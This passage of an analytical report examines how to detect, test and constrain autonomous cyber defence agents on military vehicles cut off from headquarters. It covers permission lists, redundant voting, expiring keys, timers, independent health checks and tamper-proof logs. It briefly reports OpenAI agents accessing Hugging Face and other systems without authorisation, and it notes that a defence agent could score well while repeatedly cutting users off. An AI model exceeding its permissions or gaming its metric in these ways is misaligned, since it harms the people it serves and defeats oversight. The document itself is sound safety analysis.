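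Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing to have responded quickly. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also analysed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis is therefore not an independent check on the warnings in May and June or the response after 19 July.

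These delays are not estimates of how long a battlefield malfunction would last. In two respects, a crew should detect a malfunction sooner than OpenAI did. First, OpenAI had to search billions of runs, while a vehicle has only a few computers. Second, the harm to Medicare and Hugging Face was mainly unauthorised access, which users may not notice because it can leave every service working. If a defensive agent shuts down a radio, people may need that radio within minutes and find that it doesn't work.

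In other respects, detecting a malfunction on a battlefield network could take longer. OpenAI's agents accessed systems without permission, which monitoring tools can recognise as an intrusion. A defensive agent already has permission to isolate a computer, so a mistaken isolation looks the same as a correct one. OpenAI could also review its records weeks later and compare them with what Hugging Face had separately discovered. A vehicle that never returns provides no records to review, and one that does return may have only the agent's own log.

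### What people would notice quickly

Severe failures can be detected without a statistical test. If an agent stops the engine or blanks the map during a fight, the crew knows at once that something is wrong and roughly when it happened. The crew will complain, and similar complaints from several vehicles' crews after the same software update would soon draw attention to the agent.

In the AICA design, Kott and colleagues also require the agent to send its controller, "whenever requested", data for judging how trustworthy the agent is. The human controller may be local or remote, so a crew could in principle request this data when the radio is dead. After acting on an order from the command node, the agent must also report that it succeeded or explain why it failed.

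The group's maintenance example includes an automatic version of the sequential test. The vehicle's agents start diagnostic checks, each of which sends an alert to the remote command node. An agent at the node detects that the alerts have become more frequent and requests a status report from the vehicle's agents. The same arrangement could reveal an agent that starts diagnostics or repairs too often, provided that the alerts reach the node.

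Reporting on request is weak because somebody must first think to ask, and because the answer comes from the agent whose judgement is in doubt. A controller would do better to ask for the times and types of the agent's recent actions than for its assessment of them, and to compare those with when the crew lost functions. This would work even if the agent was wrong about why it acted, as long as its log was intact.

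Other agents could watch a faulty agent when no person can. According to the appendix on security, each agent should be able to profile its neighbours' behaviour, so that it can recognise an abnormal neighbour without contacting headquarters. This could expose an agent that malware had altered on one vehicle. It would be less useful against a bad update or poor training that every agent shared, because the faulty behaviour would then look normal to all of them.

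A vehicle's crew should rarely take long to notice the loss of an important function, although they may take longer to find its cause. Delays are likely to be longest on uncrewed platforms, when the agent disables something that is not in use. If the agent on an uncrewed vessel disconnected the backup navigation receiver, the vessel would stay on course for weeks, and the fault would become apparent only when the main receiver failed.

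## Whether testing and limits on action can make the risk acceptable

Tests before deployment might have shown that the vessel's agent tended to disconnect the backup receiver. Limiting its permissions could have prevented this, and a routine check at sea could have found the fault within hours. These measures differ in how much they weaken the defence and in whether they still work when the link is down.

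### Testing before deployment

QinetiQ, a British defence company, developed a six-phase test process for Dstl to use on agents that defend military platforms. In April 2025 it described a demonstration in which it independently evaluated agents trained by three other firms. In each cycle of the process, evaluators identify the main risks, estimate them, gather evidence and revise their estimates.

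The demonstration used a simulated military communications network with a range of users and two types of attacker. The best agent was then moved to a more realistic environment. QinetiQ scored the agents on how well users could still meet their mission objectives. In one comparison, the agent ran with no attack under way, so any loss was caused by the agent itself. CAGE scores do not separate harm caused by the agent from harm caused by the attacker.

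Suppose, as an illustration, that 95% of messages arrive on time when there is no attack and no agent. During an attack, 60% arrive without the agent and 85% with it. With no attack, the agent lowers the figure from 95% to 90%. It therefore gains 25 points during attacks and loses 5 points the rest of the time. If attacks are under way for a fraction *f* of the time, the agent is worth having when

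25 × *f* > 5 × (1 − *f*)

which means when *f* is more than one sixth. A vehicle that is under attack on one day in ten would deliver more messages without this agent, although its score under attack looks excellent.

QinetiQ's account gives no scores, but it reports that the second environment exposed gaps between simulation and reality, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent trained in a simple simulation could also defend a real unmanned ground vehicle. This is weaker evidence that an agent could defend a vehicle whose crew has since swapped a radio or lost a computer.

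Testing is most useful against badly specified goals and poor transfer from training to the field. It does not weaken the defence in combat, but it delays every update while enemy malware keeps changing. The results apply to an isolated vehicle only if the testers also cut the communications link for long enough to see what the agent learns while disconnected.

### What tests cannot cover

Lohn and colleagues write that "perfect test coverage is impossible". In their example, a network of ten computers has 1,000 security settings. Even if each setting could only be on or off, the network would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. Most of those states make no difference to the agent, but testers cannot tell in advance which ones do.

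Testers can still estimate the risk from a sample. If an agent takes *n* disruptive actions and none does harm, they can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per action is below about 3/*n*. To keep the monthly risk of a failure to 5%, that chance must be about one in 11,700, so testers would need to see some 35,000 actions without harm. At 20 actions a day, one vehicle would need nearly five years. Two hundred vehicles would need nine days, but the actions would count only if the conditions resembled combat, and testers would have to start again after a substantial update to the agent. The bound also does not hold against an enemy who searches for the one state that makes the agent do harm.

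Tests of a single agent don't show what happens when many act together. Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner give an example in Kott and colleagues' report of IST-152's 2017 workshop. A network gateway learns to slow down when one source suddenly sends a lot of traffic. This is sensible for one gateway, but if every gateway has learned the same rule, the whole network slows down in an emergency, when people need it most. Blowers and her co-authors therefore want developers to test each device alone, then a group of them, and finally the group in a realistic copy of its surroundings.

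The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted tests to cover six properties besides performance. Losing the link affects each of them differently.

| Property | What the agent must do | When the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Keep up with changing threats | No updates arrive |
| Auditability | Log its decisions and reasons | Headquarters receives the log late |
| Directability | Let people redirect or stop it | Only people on board can do so |
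| Observability | Give operators an accurate, current picture | Only people on board can see it |
| Security | Resist theft and compromise | No remote team can help |
| Transferability | Work on networks unlike the one it trained on | Nobody remote can correct it |

An agent on an uncrewed platform loses directability and observability completely when the platform is out of contact. Even if the agent passed a test of all six properties at base, it would lack these two at sea, so its designers would have to compensate by restricting what it can do.

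### Limits built into the design

Blowers, Harney and Wehner write that scientists disagree about when to impose limits. Some want them from the start, while others want to let an agent learn without constraints until developers have run enough simulations, because it might find solutions that no person would think of. Blowers and her co-authors treat restriction as the first design decision. A developer can satisfy both groups by letting the agent explore freely in a simulator and restricting it in the field.

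The simplest restriction is a short list of permitted actions, enforced by software that the agent cannot alter. If the list has five actions and the vehicle has ten computers, testers have 50 combinations to examine instead of a thousand. The list limits the damage from a bad goal, an unfamiliar network or an enemy's provocation, because none of these can make the agent take an action that is not on the list. The list also works without a communications link. The drawback is that malware can survive wherever the agent is not permitted to act.

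*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a similar limit for electricity grids. Automated grid defences may isolate part of a network or reroute control traffic, but typically cannot change protection relays or operate physical switches without human authorisation. Grids have operators on duty who can give that authorisation, but on an uncrewed vehicle the same rule would prohibit such actions entirely.

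The agent can prefer permitted actions that it can undo, such as quarantining a suspect file instead of deleting it. This makes a wrong diagnosis easier to repair, even without a communications link if the means of repair is on board. But quarantined malware also stays on board and might escape.

#### Rules for each phase of a mission

The rules of engagement that Kott and colleagues require for destructive actions could vary with the phase of the mission, since an action that is safe in one phase can be dangerous in another. A commander might let the agent isolate any computer on a parked vehicle but only block single connections in combat. A crew could set the phase with a physical switch. An uncrewed vehicle would have to follow a schedule that may be out of date, so the strictest rules should apply whenever the phase is uncertain. An enemy who learns that the agent is most restricted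 in combat can program his malware to wait until then.

Benoît LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier, also writing in Kott and colleagues' workshop report, link an agent's freedom to the restrictions on radio emissions. Some actions would be reflexes that need no approval and that people cannot override. Others would need an order or, if none could arrive, would follow a default that people had chosen beforehand. A third group would have no default, and the agent would have to wait for outside information. The three writers give the example of a missile that needs satellite data to find a target over the horizon.

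A designer could require the agent to get approval before shutting down the last radio, and to treat silence as a refusal. This would reverse AICA's usual rule that an agent decides locally when nobody answers. It would prevent a mistaken shutdown during an outage, but it would let malware keep using that radio until somebody replied.

#### Separation and voting

Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar suggest in the same report that designers could physically separate lethal functions from everything the agent can reach. A person or conventional software would control the weapons. This separation still works when the link is lost, and it should stop a faulty agent from firing a gun. But the agent could still disable the gun by isolating the navigation computer that the gun needs for aiming. The agent also could not reach malware inside the weapon, so other defences would have to deal with it.

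Thomas and Drašar also propose redundant agents that vote, for example three different implementations that act only when two agree. If each would make a harmful choice in 0.5% of cases, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so is

3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.000075

or about one in 13,400. Over a month of 600 actions, the risk of at least one failure falls from 95% to about 4%. But agents that trained on the same simulator will probably share some mistakes. If only a tenth of each agent's errors are common to all three, the monthly risk is about 29%.

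The effect on defence depends on how familiar the attack is. If each agent recognises an attack 80% of the time, at least two of the three will recognise it 90% of the time. If the attack is new and each agent recognises it only 30% of the time, at least two will recognise it 22% of the time. The vote works without an outside link if all three agents are on board, but running them takes roughly three times the computing power of running one, which a small drone may not have.

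#### An agent outside its network

IST-152's limits on copying make an agent less likely to spread, but the agent's owner also needs a way to deal with one that ends up somewhere it shouldn't be. Blowers, Harney and Wehner cite Stuxnet, malware that was built for one target but spread beyond it and had unintended effects.

One solution is a permit that expires unless headquarters renews it. On a ten-day patrol under radio silence, a one-day permit would disable a healthy agent on the second day. A two-week permit would last the patrol but let a stray agent run for up to two weeks. A better check for an isolated vehicle would be a cryptographic key in the computer's hardware, which needs no link to headquarters. Without the key, the agent could not take disruptive actions. However, if a crew borrowed a computer from another unit, the agent on it might lack the right key, so it should keep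 watching and raising alerts instead of deleting itself.

### Changing an agent's priorities without retraining it

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues at the American company Kitware reported a military-funded attempt to correct an agent's goals after training. They used a modified version of the second CAGE Challenge with three critical servers, for authentication, a database and a web front end, and deliberately left these servers out of the agent's reward. The trained agent protected them no better than an agent that only watched the network.

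The researchers then wrote a second policy, which favours actions that protect the critical servers' confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on the operator's choice. They combined the two policies as

π = (1 − α) × π₁ + α × π₂

where π₁ gives the trained agent's probability of choosing each action and π₂ gives the second policy's. When α is 0, the trained agent is unchanged, and when α is 1, the second policy has full control. In the adaptive version, a fixed rule sets α to 1 while the agent observes that an attacker has hit a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with a bonus for protecting those servers.

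The table shows availability results, averaged over five trained agents and 100 runs. Damage is a weighted index of successful attacks on the critical servers, so lower is better. The score covers the rest of the network and has a maximum of zero. Runs lasted 200 steps on the smaller network and 400 on the larger one.

| Agent | Damage, 16 computers | Score, 16 computers | Damage, 46 computers | Score, 46 computers |
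|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| Standard training | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Bonus in training | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.48 | −2,974 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 |

The training bonus worked very well on the small network and largely failed on the larger one, while the adaptive agent protected the critical servers equally well on both. When the priority was availability on the larger network, however, the adaptive agent lost more points on the other computers than an agent that did nothing. This result, from Mujtaba and colleagues' own figures, contradicts their conclusion that their method preserves the agent's core performance. The loss was much smaller when the priority was confidentiality, where the adaptive agent scored −3,264.

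The study's measure of availability also leaves out the harm an agent does by interrupting service. Restoring a hacked server counts in favour of availability, even though the restoration interrupts service for a step. An agent could therefore score well while repeatedly taking servers away from their users.

The method is still a promising way to correct a goal that omits something important, because a commander could change the priorities the night before a mission without training a new agent. The switching rule relies on the agent's own observations, so it works without a link but can be triggered by a false alarm. It also reacts late, because the agent detects the damage only one step after the attack.

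### Checks and reversals during a mission

An independent health check tests whether the vehicle's functions still work, whatever the agent has recorded. On the unmanned vessel, a separate program could request a position from the backup receiver every hour. It would detect the disconnection after half an hour on average, instead of weeks later when the main receiver failed. The program could also test the radio during radio silence by transmitting into a dummy load, a device that absorbs the signal.

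Such checks are the most direct remedy for faults in functions that nobody is using. They work without a link, but an alert is of little use on a vessel with nobody aboard, so the program that runs the checks also needs authority to undo the agent's recent actions. An enemy who captures that program could use this authority to switch the defence off. The agent may also mistake the test traffic for an attack.

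#### An isolation that lasts ten minutes

Designers can also make an action temporary by default. Suppose an agent suspects malware on a vehicle's navigation computer and isolates the computer at 14:00. A timer that the agent cannot control reconnects the computer at 14:10, unless a crew member or an independent check confirms the attack.

If the alarm was false, nobody confirms it and navigation returns after ten minutes. Without the timer, the computer might have stayed isolated until the link came back, which took two and a half hours in the Starlink outage of July 2025. If the alarm was true, somebody has to confirm it to keep the computer isolated. Otherwise, the malware regains its connection at 14:10.

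To compare the options, we assume that each minute without navigation causes 1 unit of harm, and that the malware causes 600 units if nothing stops it. We also assume that isolation stops it completely, and that an independent check confirms 80% of real attacks and no false alarms.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Harm if the alarm is true | Average if 20% of alarms are true |
|---|---|---|---|
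| No isolation | 0 | 600 | 120 |
| Isolation until the link returns | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Ten minutes, with no means of confirming | 10 | 610 | 130 |
| Ten minutes, with the independent check | 10 | 242 | 56 |

The 242 is an average of the loss from confirmed attacks, which is 150 minutes of isolation, and the loss from missed ones, which is 610. With these numbers, combining the timer and the check is best when the chance of a real attack is between about 3% and 60%. Above about 60%, the agent should isolate the computer until help is available. A timer with no way to confirm an attack is worse than leaving the computer alone, because the vehicle loses navigation for ten minutes and then the malware resumes.

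The timer still works when the link is lost, but headquarters can no longer send confirmation. On a crewed vehicle the crew can be asked instead, while an uncrewed vehicle depends entirely on the independent check. Designers must also decide whether the agent may isolate the same computer again on the same evidence. Allowing it means a persistent false alarm could keep navigation off for most of the day, but forbidding it means the agent can't use that evidence to isolate malware that survived the first attempt.

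A time limit works best for blocks and isolations, which are easy to lift. A deleted file can't be restored when the limit expires unless the agent kept a copy. The limit also controls how long a mistake lasts but not how severe it is, and ten minutes without steering may be too long under fire.

#### Logs outside the agent

A separate recorder could store every command that the vehicle's computers receive from the agent, without letting the agent change old entries. Investigators would then have the commands themselves, even if the agent's account of them was wrong. A display could show the crew a short list of the agent's actions, such as disabling a radio, with the time of each. The list would shorten the search for the cause of a fault, but it would not help anyone notice a fault in a function they were not using.

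The recorder works without a link, although headquarters has to wait for its contents and loses them if the vehicle is destroyed. An enemy who captured the recorder could study how the agent responds. Encryption would reduce that risk, but the crew would need a key to read the full record, and the enemy might capture the key too.

#### The GUARD contract

In January 2026 the US Army awarded a contract worth about $6.3 million for GUARD (Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense), a prototype tool for recognising unpredictable AI behaviour. According to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems*, the software will represent an AI system's policies and behaviour as a network of inputs, actions and events. Analysts will use these "Behavior-Event Graphs" before, during and after field tests to look for unplanned behaviour and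 draw up risk profiles.

GUARD is designed for AI-enabled autonomous systems in general. For a cyber defence agent, a GUARD graph might connect an unfamiliar radio address to a blocked message, and the blocked message to a lost request for artillery fire. That could expose a harmful chain of events before a battle. The graph would miss any connection its builders had left out, such as the one between navigation data and a gun that uses it only when firing on the move. Analysis around field tests needs no battlefield link, and it weakens the defence only if the Army restricts an agent because of it. It would not by itself catch a malfunction that begins halfway through a patrol.

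### Authorising what remains

An official still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. QinetiQ lists acceptance frameworks for defence among the work still to do. Lohn and colleagues propose grades of autonomy and want policymakers to set acceptance criteria to go with them. Thomas and Drašar expect standard classes of agent, so that officials could admit a whole class to a type of platform without evaluating every agent from the beginning. This would save time, but two vehicles of the same type may have different wiring or missions.

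Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that when software acts faster than people can, people exercise authority when they design it rather than when it acts. The official who approves the list of actions an agent may take on a jammed vehicle is therefore approving every later use of them, including in situations that nobody tested. It would make sense to approve each action separately for each phase of a mission. A few weeks of trials might justify letting an agent set up decoys anywhere, or isolate an idle computer for ten minutes on a parked vehicle. Permission to shut down steering in combat would need far stronger evidence, which no public trial has yet produced.
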